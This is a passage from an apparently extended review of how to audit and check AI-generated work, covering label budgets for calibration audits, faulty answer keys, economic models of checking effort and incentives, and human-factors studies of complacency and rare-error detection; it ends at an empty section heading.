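By Wang's figures, measuring calibration to within one percentage point takes 10,000 labels when the model is wrong 1% of the time and 300,000 when it is wrong 30% of the time, so the better model is easier to audit. But if the auditor wants a margin no larger than the error rate q, the better model is harder to audit, because the number of labels needed grows as 1/q², from 10,000 at an error rate of 1% to a million at 0.1%.

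The slogan is therefore true if the standard tightens as the model improves, but not if it stays fixed. A desk that wants fewer than 1% of its briefs to be wrong benefits from a better model, because a model with an error rate of 0.1% passes the audit of 299 briefs far more often than one with 0.5%. An error rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1% would give that desk one more wrong brief a year, but it would give a company that handles a million payments 1,000 more failures, which may justify the larger audit.

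### Auditing without labels

Labels are the expensive part of an audit. An auditor can instead ask the model how sure it is, compare repeated answers or have another model act as judge. Wang proves that none of these methods can guarantee an accurate estimate of calibration error, however many times the auditor runs them.

The proof compares two worlds in which the model receives the same questions, gives the same answers and reports the same confidence. Its confidence is accurate in one world and badly wrong in the other. A method that doesn't use the correct answers has identical data in both worlds, so it must return the same estimate. If the true calibration errors are 0 and 1, that estimate is off by at least a half in one of the worlds. As printed, the proof adds the gap between confidence and accuracy to an already high confidence, which would put the model's accuracy above 100%. The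 proof works almost unchanged if nearly all the confident answers in the second world are wrong instead.

This is a worst case, and an auditor could easily rule it out because the model's accuracy also differs between the two worlds. If the model is right 99% of the time in one world and nearly always wrong in the other, a handful of labels is enough to tell them apart. But if it is wrong 1% of the time in one and 2% in the other, unlabelled data still can't separate them, and doing so takes hundreds of labels or more.

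The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows nothing about how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth. In practice, the auditor may know how accurate the judge was on earlier, labelled questions, which is useful if the new questions are similar. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the judge's estimate is far too low, as it was in the study by Rajput and colleagues.

### Choosing what to test

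An auditor who can choose which answers to label, based on the model's confidence, does much better than one who samples at random. In Wang's scheme, the auditor uses half the labels to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. Once the auditor knows the direction at each level, the remaining labels go into ordinary averages. The estimation error falls to about √(q/m) and no longer depends on L. With 10,000 labels and an error rate of 1%, the estimation error is about 0.1 percentage points, compared with one point for random sampling, again leaving out constants.

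The scheme needs many answers at each confidence level being tested. The models in Wang's experiments gave more than 99% confidence on between 77% and 92% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so there may be few answers at other levels.

Wang's boldest claim is that auditing a ten-step agent takes 1,024 times as much effort as auditing a single model, because if each step can double the steepness L, ten steps can multiply it by 1,024. But Wang treats this upper limit on the whole system's steepness as the actual value, and a real system may be far below it. In the one real pipeline tested, which had two steps, the estimated steepness was 3.05, against 1.41 for a single model. The claim also does not apply to the plain error rate. An auditor who checks 299 finished briefs and finds no mistakes can put the same 1% limit on the error rate of a ten-step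 agent as on that of a single model.

The experiments provide little evidence about rare errors. They used five multiple-choice tests with about 27,000 questions, and the detailed results cover three models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-Next-80B). Error rates ranged from 4% to 66%, except in one row where Llama-4-Maverick got every one of 701 questions wrong on a test with two options per question. This is almost certainly a processing fault, because guessing would get about half of them right.

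The evidence that a model's confidence is unrelated to the size of its calibration gap is also weak. The abstract reports no significant correlation in 80% of cases, but the main text gives 89%. The published p-values imply that some of these correlations were computed from as few as three groups of answers, which is too few for a nonsignificant result to be evidence that no correlation exists.

On MMLU's 14,042 questions, where Llama-3.1-405B was wrong 16% of the time, the margin was 0.6 points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. Wang also compared published scores for leading models from 2023 to 2025 and judged 23% of the 64 pairwise differences to be borderline or too small to verify. On GPQA Diamond, an expert science test with 198 questions, Wang could not clearly separate any of the three pairs of models. The models are out of date but the tests are no larger, so a lead of a point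 or two on a test the size of GPQA Diamond is still very weak evidence that one model is better.

### When the answer key is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the auditor's labels are right. Suppose that the answer key is wrong on 200 of 10,000 test questions, and that a model gets 100 questions wrong, spread evenly over the test. The recorded errors will include about 98 real errors and about 198 correct answers marked wrong. Two thirds of the recorded errors are then due to mistakes in the key, and the recorded error rate is about 3% instead of the true 1%.

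If a new model gets only ten questions wrong, its recorded error rate is about 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement looks like a reduction of less than a third. Adding more questions of the same quality doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the recorded error rate more precise and doesn't bring it closer to the true rate. Even a perfect model would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of completing an audit of 299 such questions without a recorded error.

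Answer-key errors on this scale are common enough to matter. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, corrected a test in which a model has to pick the dictionary sense that fits a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, and three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, with at least two having to agree on the decision. The review changed 211 answers and removed 56 items with no usable answer. On the corrected test, the best model scores 95.6%, and the three leading families of models are too close to rank.

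Philippov and colleagues used AI models to relabel older systems' training data. Those systems then scored several points higher on other tests with no change to their design, so some of their apparent limitations were due to faults in the training data.

Correction has limits because the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items. Some of the dictionary's distinctions are finer than trained readers can reliably draw, so those items have no firm ground truth, and a model's "error" on them may be a reasonable reading. Agreement and accuracy both rose when similar senses were merged.

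*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models to find suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong key or no objective answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. The filter works well, but a benchmark with 3% faulty items after filtering can't measure an error rate of 1%. Benchmark makers also copy errors when they reuse questions from earlier benchmarks. One leading reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with the detected wrong labels 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. It may have learned the faulty keys in training, in which case the benchmark counts its wrong answers as correct.

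### Getting more from a small budget

Suppose a desk has 10,000 figures from AI drafts and can check only 600 by hand. If it picks them at random and about 1% are wrong, it will find about six errors. It can do better with an AI checker that marks 500 of the 10,000 figures as suspicious and passes the other 9,500. The desk then draws a random sample from each group (stratified sampling), taking a larger share of the suspicious figures because they are more likely to be wrong.

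| Group | Figures | Checked by hand | Found wrong | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked suspicious | 500 | 200 | 32 | 80 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 400 | 1 | 24 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 33 | 104 |

The checker marked 500 figures, which alone would imply an error rate of 5%. The hand checks lower this estimate to 1.04%. The AI labels still help because they separate the figures into a group where errors are common and one where they are rare. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 600 random checks. A purely random sample would need about 1,500 checks to match that precision.

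The upper limit on the error rate hardly falls, though. One error in a sample of 400 passed figures is consistent with an error rate of up to 1.2% in that group, or about 110 errors. Even if the estimate of 80 errors in the suspicious group were exact, the upper limit for the whole set would be about 1.9%, compared with just under 2% from a random sample of 600 with six errors. The limit stays high because the passed group contains nearly all the figures, and the rule of three applies to it in full. AI labels therefore give the desk a better estimate of its error rate, but on their own they don't greatly reduce the checking needed to guarantee a low one.

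Finding errors to fix them is a different job from measuring how common they are. If the desk checks all 500 figures that the checker flagged as suspicious, it will remove about 80 errors, compared with about five if it checks 500 at random. But it then has no measurement of the error rate among the figures that the checker passed. Philippov and colleagues' cleaned test has the same gap, because the lexicographers reviewed only what the models had flagged.

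The guarantee takes fewer tests when some outputs can be proved correct. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail less than once in a billion runs. Random testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure, but if a proof covers most of the possible inputs, only the rest need testing. Suppose a script matches 8,000 of the desk's 10,000 figures exactly against the companies' published data. The desk can then show that fewer than 0.1% of all the figures are wrong by showing that fewer than 0.5% of the other 2,000 are wrong, which takes about 600 checks without an error instead of 2,995.

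This works only if the script tests the right thing. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product in use. The script can confirm that a revenue figure matches the filing, but the brief is still wrong if the client asked about a different quarter.

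## Economic models of how much to check

A desk that knows its model's error rate still has to decide how long to spend checking each brief. Checking takes time on every brief but helps only with the few that are wrong. Several theoretical papers model this tradeoff, and they differ mainly in who does the checking, what that person believes about the model, and who bears the loss when an error is missed.

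### When to stop looking

Lijo borrows a formula from search theory, which analysts worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, a checker who spends V minutes will find it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find it. When κ is five minutes, the checker finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten, so each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. Repairing an error that the checker finds takes R minutes, and a missed error takes up c minutes of someone's time later.

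An extra minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute elsewhere. After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the checker has not found is q·e^(−V/κ). If there is such an error, the next minute finds it with probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The checker should therefore continue until q·e^(−V/κ) has fallen to κ/(c − R), which Lijo writes as q†. This is the break-even error rate, because if q is below it, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves. Solving for V gives the best checking time, κ ln(q/q†).

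In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so an escaped error takes ten hours to put right. The break-even rate is 5/590, or 0.85%. The last column below adds the time spent on checking, repairs and escaped errors.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Detection probability (d) | Escaped errors | Expected cost per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.97 | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
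| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.92 | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.15 | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |
| 0.1% | None | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6 minutes |

As q falls from 10% to 1%, d falls from 0.92 to 0.15. A well-informed checker would choose this reduction even without becoming bored or careless. Escaped errors stay at 0.85% because the checker always stops at the same level of remaining risk, and a better model starts closer to that level. The desk saves a good deal of time with the better model, but its clients receive as many wrong briefs as before until q drops below 0.85%.

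Clients gain more from drafts that are easier to check. If every figure came with a link to the right page of the filing, κ might fall from 5 minutes to 2.5. The break-even rate would then fall to 0.42%, so half as many errors would escape. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst would need 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. At an error rate of 1%, the analyst would check for longer, about two minutes instead of 0.8, because they would find more errors per minute with the links.

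### Other kinds of search

The constant escape rate depends on the search formula. When Lijo tried curves on which an undiscovered error becomes easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the escape rate drifted as the model improved. The formula also assumes that the checker reads for the full V minutes even after finding an error. If the checker stops at the first one, the share of drafts that go out wrong rises slightly as the model improves, from 0.60% at an error rate of 30% to 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

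The assumption that a search never finishes causes a larger departure. A brief with nine figures needs only nine comparisons. Suppose each comparison takes three minutes and always exposes a wrong figure, and that every figure is equally likely to be the wrong one. The ninth comparison is then worth as much as the first, so the analyst should check either everything or nothing. Checking everything takes 27 minutes and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, so checking breaks even when 4.5% of briefs contain a wrong figure, leaving out repairs.

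The analyst checks every figure when the model gets 10% of briefs wrong, so no errors escape. If the model gets only 4% wrong, the analyst checks nothing and those 4% go out with errors. Clients are therefore worse off with the more accurate model, even though the expected loss per brief falls from 27 minutes to 24.

The total cost falls whatever the shape of the search. For any given amount of checking, the total cost is lower when errors are rarer, so the total cost at the best amount must be lower too. This means a checker who knows the error rate and bears all the costs is always better off with a more accurate model.

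### The cost of too much trust

Now suppose the model gets 10% of briefs wrong but the analyst believes it gets 1% wrong. The analyst checks each brief for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of briefs go out with an error instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per brief, but the extra errors leave the desk with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per brief.

Lijo gives a general formula for this loss. If the analyst underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still thinks some checking is worthwhile, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m). The formula also covers mistrust, where the analyst overestimates the error rate and m is below one. An analyst who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes per brief, so someone who is unsure of the error rate should guess high.

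Over-trust does little harm once a model's error rate is close to the break-even rate. Compared with the best policy, an analyst who skips the check loses about four seconds per brief at an error rate of 1%, but almost 16 minutes at 5%. The risky models are accurate enough to look reliable but still wrong several times as often as the break-even rate.

The exact losses depend on the exponential formula, but Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a checker who believes errors are rarer never spends more time checking or lets fewer errors through. In 11 of 12 comparisons on the other curves, over-trust led to less checking and more escaped errors, and in the remaining one it made no difference.

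### When someone else pays

So far the checker has counted the whole loss from an escaped error, but in practice much of it falls on a colleague or a client. If the analyst bears only a tenth of the loss, c is 60 minutes for the analyst and the break-even rate rises to 10%. At an error rate of 9%, nearly 12 minutes of checking would be best for the desk as a whole, but the analyst would do none.

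*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict between a worker and an institution. The worker can also do the task by hand, an option that Lijo's theory leaves out. Because the payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks the worker hands over to the model, the worker hands over all of them or none, and a tiny change in skill or in the model can cause a switch from one to the other.

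In their illustrative example, a better model can lead to worse work. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker is poor at spotting errors, and doing a task by hand takes 2 units of effort. To save that effort, the worker will hand the task to the model once it is right more than about 61% of the time, even though the success rate is lower. The institution gains 14 units from a success, loses 12 from a failure and deducts only 30% of the worker's effort, so it wants the worker to hand over tasks only when the model is right at least 73% of the time.

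When the model improves from 60% to 62%, the worker switches from doing everything by hand to accepting everything unchecked, and the success rate drops from 75% to 62%. This happens even though nobody misjudges the model or reasons incorrectly. The problem goes away once the model is more accurate than the worker, because both sides then prefer even unchecked delegation to work by hand. They still disagree about how much the worker should check. This disagreement is the relevant one for residual errors, which by definition come from models that are usually right.

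### Paying for correct work

The desk could settle the dispute by paying the analyst to check, but it may see only whether a brief turns out to be right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argued in 2025 that paying for accuracy works less well as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When the model is nearly always right, an analyst who checks nothing has nearly as good a record as one who checks everything, so the desk must offer a very large reward for accuracy to make checking worth the effort.

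Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In the simplest case, the analyst earns a bonus w for each correct brief and catches an error with probability d(e), where e is the analyst's effort and k(e) is the cost of that effort. A prime denotes the rate of increase with effort.

- The analyst's expected payoff is w[1 − q(1 − d(e))] − k(e).
- It is highest where w·q·d′(e) = k′(e), so w = k′(e) / (q·d′(e)).

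As the error rate q falls, the desk has to raise the bonus in proportion to 1/q to get the same effort from the analyst. With Lijo's search formula and κ at five minutes, getting an analyst to catch 90% of errors takes a bonus worth 50/q minutes of pay for each correct brief. That is 500 minutes at an error rate of 10% and 5,000 at 1%. No desk would pay that much, since the checking takes 11.5 minutes and writing the whole brief by hand takes 90.

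A more elaborate bonus can help but can't remove the problem. For example, the desk could pay only for a run of 100 correct briefs, since a careless analyst is more likely to make an error somewhere in 100 briefs than in one. But if q is small enough, even 100 unchecked briefs will almost certainly be right, so careful and careless records look the same again. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the required pay grows without limit as q shrinks. But the minimum pay they prove necessary grows much more slowly than 1/q. For someone indifferent to risk, it triples as q falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the simple bonus has to grow a hundredfold.

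Two features of this argument limit how far it applies. One is that it assumes pay can't be negative. A fine of 5,000 minutes' pay for each wrong brief would motivate the analyst as strongly as a bonus of 5,000 minutes' pay for each right one. At an error rate of 1%, an analyst who caught 90% of errors would be fined on one brief in 1,000. That averages five minutes' pay per brief, which the desk could offset with a small rise in basic pay. But each fine would be about two weeks' wages, and at an error rate of 0.1% it would have to be about five months' wages. Few employers could impose fines that large. The threat of dismissal, or of losing a professional licence, may work in a similar way for some jobs.

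The argument also holds effort constant, although the desk should want less checking from a better model. In Lijo's example, for an analyst to check for exactly as long as the desk would like, the bonus must equal the full cost of an escaped error, about ten hours' pay. This is true at every error rate above the break-even, so the bonus doesn't rise as the model improves. It is still far too expensive, because at an error rate of 10% this ideal amount of checking saves only 42 minutes per brief compared with no checking. A desk that can pay only for correct briefs will probably give up on checking while it is still worth doing.

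The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which summarises Bastani and Cachon's work for managers, lists three ways firms might rationally respond: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related effect in which better AI can raise workers' pay. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so firms have to pay workers more to make an effort.

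Many firms can also see more than the final result. The desk could ask the analyst to note the page where each figure appears, or log which filings the analyst opened. If it bases pay on these records, the analyst's incentive no longer depends on the error rate. The paradox is therefore strongest in work where careful thought leaves no record, such as reading a contract for a missing clause.

### Paying for seeded errors

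Yin and colleagues propose that the desk seed some drafts with errors and pay the analyst a bonus b for each seeded error corrected. If a share ρ of the drafts contains a seeded error, the analyst expects to earn ρ·b·d(e) and chooses the effort at which ρ·b·d′(e) = k′(e). The error rate q no longer appears in the equation, so the incentive stays the same however good the model becomes.

With Lijo's search formula, a desk that seeds an error in one draft in 20 and wants the analyst to catch 90% of errors has to pay 1,000 minutes' wages for each seeded error corrected. This averages 45 minutes' wages per brief, compared with 5,000 under the simple bonus at an error rate of 1%. Catching half the errors costs five minutes' wages per brief.

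Even when seeding makes checking feasible, the checking may take more time than it saves. At an error rate of 1%, catching 90% of natural errors saves the desk just over five minutes per brief, but the checking takes 45. If each missed error wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, the saving would be about nine hours per brief, far more than the time spent checking. The scheme therefore suits work in which errors are rare but have very serious consequences.

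The method also has several practical requirements:

- The desk has to know the right answer for each seeded draft, and to remove any error the analyst misses before a client sees it.
- The analyst must know the scheme exists but be unable to recognise a seeded draft without checking it.
- Seeded errors have to resemble the model's own, or the analyst will learn to look for the wrong thing.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of seeded errors. The desk can alter a correct draft, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce unnatural mistakes, or it can reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected. Real mistakes are harder to recognise, but a good model produces few of them, and those from an older model may be ones the current model no longer makes. If the desk can't alter the drafts, it can hand out tasks it expects the model to fail, but this changes the mix of work.

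The paper tests its approach by simulating the labelling of survey and protein data for statistical estimates. Seeding, combined with a method for choosing which items to label, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. The simulated labellers responded to money exactly as the theory predicts, so these figures show little about how real people would behave.

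*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that adjust to the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed. The bonuses could also lead people to rely less on the AI where it was clearly better than they were.

Seeding errors is still a more sensible way to keep analysts alert than choosing a less reliable model. Both give analysts more errors to find, but the desk knows where the seeded ones are.

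### When trust grows faster than accuracy

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) also model how many projects a person takes on. The worker in their model has limited time and can either spend more of it on each project or complete more projects. A larger AI system makes each project more likely to succeed with the same human effort.

If the worker judges the system correctly, a larger system always improves the total result, because the worker moves time from projects that no longer need it to new ones. If the worker overrates the system, the worker takes too much effort away from each project, and over some range of sizes the total result gets worse as the system grows. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. If the worker underrates the system, growth still improves the result, but more slowly.

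Lijo's numbers can produce a similar dip. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, but an analyst who used to know the true rate now believes it is 0.5% and stops checking. Escaped errors rise from 0.85% to 5%, and the expected loss per brief rises from 18 minutes to 30. If the analyst still doesn't check as the model improves, the error rate must fall to about 3% before the desk is better off than it was at the start.

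The dip occurs only if trust grows faster than accuracy. In Lijo's theory, an analyst who always believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses time whenever the true error rate is above the break-even rate, but each improvement in the model still lowers the desk's total cost. Only experiments can establish whether people's trust does grow faster than accuracy as models improve.

Qi and Wang also consider the firm's profit. The firm pays for the AI on each project, so it prefers fewer projects with more human effort than the worker would choose. This conflict gets worse when the worker overrates the AI. Underrating it can bring the worker's choices closer to what the firm wants, so correcting a worker's excessive doubt can reduce profit. The firm can charge workers for part of the AI's cost to make them use it more selectively. When the AI is expensive, the firm should pay more of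 the cost, or workers will stop using it.

### Uncertain error rates and harder errors

All these theories assume that people weigh costs and benefits correctly. Lijo cites an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues that gives some support for this, in which people weighed the effort of checking against the stakes. An AI reviewer that Lijo tested also weighed effort against stakes, but it nearly always checked everything or nothing.

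The basic versions also treat the error rate as known. An analyst who is uncertain should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by probability, because the expected cost rises in proportion to the error rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model gets 0.5% of briefs wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 10% wrong. The average is 1.45%, which justifies nearly three minutes of checking, even though the most likely rate, 0.5%, justifies none.

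Checking also shows whether the error rate has changed, a benefit that Lijo's formula leaves out. Suppose a desk fully checks only one in 20 briefs from a model with an error rate of 0.5%. An update then raises the rate to 5%. The desk has to check 14 briefs for an even chance of seeing an error, and by then about 280 briefs have gone out, 14 of them wrong. Without spot checks, it would have to wait for a client to complain. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, because they verify selectively and don't explore enough.

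Another questionable assumption is that κ stays the same as models improve, because the errors that remain in a good model's output may take longer to find. If κ doubles from 5 to 10 minutes while the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the break-even rate rises to 1.7%, the analyst stops checking, and the share of wrong briefs that go out rises slightly, from 0.85% to 1%.

Checkers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. In this model, people learn from the AI's failures on cases they work through themselves and lose skill on cases they leave to it, so the less often the AI fails, the more cases they must work through to keep their skill. The share they must work through is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the rate of learning and γ the rate of loss. If φ is ten times γ,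 that share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from the AI. The effect is weaker if people also learn from checking correct output, but it disappears only if they learn as much from that as from diagnosing a failure.

Lijo's theory also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. But if errors cluster, finding one wrong figure is a good reason to check the rest, so a fixed checking time is too long for most drafts and too short for the bad ones. An analyst who adjusts the checking time to the errors found should do better than the table suggests.

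### Letting rare errors through

A firm that stops checking, as in the contracting paradox, has sometimes made the right decision. In Lijo's example, a desk whose model gets 0.5% of briefs wrong would spend 11.5 minutes per brief to catch 90% of the errors, and would save less than three minutes per brief. Its clients are no worse off than when it checked the work of a model that got 10% of briefs wrong, because 0.5% of briefs now reach them with an error instead of 0.85%. The money spent on checking could go to something that helps them more.

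This conclusion depends heavily on the cost of an escaped error, c, which is fixed in the theories. If one escaped error in 100 costs 1,000 hours and the rest cost ten, the average cost doubles and the break-even rate falls to 0.42%, so the desk should check each brief for just under a minute. A good model may also raise the cost, because colleagues copy more from briefs they trust. If this makes the cost ten times as high, the break-even rate falls to 0.08%, and the desk should spend nine minutes checking each brief from a model with an error rate of 0.5%.

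A desk that ignores its clients' losses will stop checking too early. One remedy is to make it liable for those losses. In a theoretical paper, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh conclude that it can be desirable to hold an AI system's operator liable instead of its developer, but only if this leads the operator to monitor the system. If monitoring costs more than it saves, even counting the clients' losses, liability changes who pays for the errors but doesn't reduce them.

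### Failures that people can predict

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative also argues that "specialization beats uniform reliability" when deciding which models to build or buy. A model that is strong on some tasks and weak on others is easier to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random, provided people know which tasks it is strong and weak on.

Lijo's example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a tenth of the desk's briefs are about banks. One model gets 1% of all briefs wrong, at random. A second gets 10% of the bank briefs wrong and none of the others, so its overall error rate is also 1%. A third gets 30% of the bank briefs wrong and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 3%.

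| Model | Overall error rate | Average checking time | Escaped errors | Expected cost per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread at random | 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| Errors in bank briefs only | 1% | 1.2 minutes | 0.085% | 1.8 minutes |
| More errors, in bank briefs only | 3% | 1.8 minutes | 0.085% | 2.6 minutes |

The third model would rank last of the three on an accuracy leaderboard. It makes three times as many mistakes as the first, but a tenth as many mistakes reach the clients. The analyst spends almost 18 minutes on each bank brief and none on the other briefs.

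This advantage depends on knowing where the errors are. If the analyst mistakenly thought the weak spot was insurance, the analyst would miss all of the third model's errors. In Ahuja's study, the models' stated confidence was little help in locating errors, but a refusal to answer can at least show the analyst where to look.

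## Experiments on how well people catch rare errors

Lijo's search formula gives the time a well-informed checker should spend on a brief. Experiments are needed to find out how long people actually spend checking and whether they notice an error when they look at it. Psychologists were running such experiments with flight simulators and X-ray images of luggage long before language models existed.

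### Monitoring a machine that usually works

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

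After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with steady reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability changed. This was the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Because the experiment compared steady with changing reliability, it doesn't show on its own that people watch a more reliable machine less closely.

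When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So complacency in this experiment seems to come from dividing attention between several tasks. An analyst who checks briefs between client calls is more at risk of complacency than one who only checks briefs.

Later studies of reliability have mixed results. In a dissertation on highly reliable systems, Bailey found that people trusted a system more as its reliability rose, and monitored it less well as their trust grew. But *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) reports that reliability had no clear overall effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. They rejected less of it from the more reliable system only when the display was highly transparent. The standard for "reliable" is also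 lower in this field than for a good language model. The most reliable display in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) was 95% reliable, meaning it failed one time in 20.

### Searching for rare targets

Research on visual search has tested target rates closer to the error rates of current models. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

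The effect is large, but far fewer targets escaped in total when they were rare. A 7% miss rate means 35 missed targets in 1,000 scans that contain 500, while a 30% miss rate means three in 1,000 scans that contain ten. The share missed grew about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer, so this result gives no reason to expect more errors to escape with a better model. It does mean a desk would gain less from the better model than its error rate suggests.

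The finding has held up well. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large effect on people's decisions, with no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. Small studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare-target conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Very few went below 1%, so there is also little evidence at the error rates that the best models reach on easy tasks.

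*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites real-world miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These figures come without comparable miss rates for common targets, so rarity may explain only part of them.

### A stricter standard or less looking

People can miss more targets because they are worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity, and the amount of evidence a person requires the criterion. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms.

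Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 briefs, ten of which are wrong, and queries any with figures that look odd. With a lenient criterion, the analyst misses 7% of the wrong briefs and queries 6.4% of the right ones. Suppose the analyst then adopts a stricter criterion, with the same sensitivity, and misses 30% of the wrong briefs. Under standard signal detection theory, the analyst would now query only 0.7% of the right ones. That is about 56 fewer needless queries, but about two more wrong briefs get through. If a needless query wastes ten minutes and an escaped error wastes ten hours, as in Lijo's example, the stricter criterion avoids about nine hours of needless queries but adds about 23 hours wasted on escaped errors.

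Caruso and colleagues found that rarity makes people's criterion much stricter but doesn't reliably change their sensitivity. People may still be paying less attention, however. A leading account of the effect includes a second threshold, for when to stop searching, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked directly at fewer objects when targets were rare.

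For the briefs, giving up early is probably the bigger danger. An analyst with the filing open can see whether a revenue figure matches, so a stricter criterion would make little difference. But an analyst who expects no errors may look up three figures instead of nine. The criterion matters more when someone reads a draft without the filings and has to decide whether a margin seems odd enough to check.

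The visual search results also apply to document checking better than the older vigilance research does. In vigilance experiments, the signal appears briefly and disappears, whereas an X-ray image or a legal brief stays in view until the checker moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this point about medical screening.

Feedback affects how strict people become about what counts as a target. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right, presumably because they learned from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers that targets are rare. Without feedback, the shift disappeared in experiments on road hazards and on identifying cancerous blood cells. In some classification tasks it reversed, and people began to count milder cases as targets. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies may overstate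 the effect for jobs with little feedback. Analysts on a desk rarely hear about the errors they missed, which should reduce the shift. But an analyst who looks up 200 correct figures still gets feedback, because each lookup confirms that the model was right.

### Attempts to make people miss less

Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback. Afterwards, people found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

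Other researchers have had some success by changing people's expectations or rewards. In one simulated mammogram task, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too willing to report cancer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. The evidence on slowing people down conflicts. Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which enforced delays did help.

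Seeded targets work on the same principle as the bursts. Airports project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of real bags, so screeners see threats more often than passengers carry them. The laboratory evidence for seeding is less encouraging than its wide use might suggest. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Double screening takes twice the labour, so seeding could still be worthwhile if it does about as well with less labour. Researchers are still working on the method, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the low-prevalence effect as particularly stubborn.

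A remedy that makes people more suspicious also increases false alarms. In a hospital, a false alarm may lead to a biopsy. On the research desk, the analyst can resolve one in three minutes by opening a filing, so seeding errors is more likely to be worthwhile there, whether or not the desk pays for finding them.

### Checking AI drafts and suggestions

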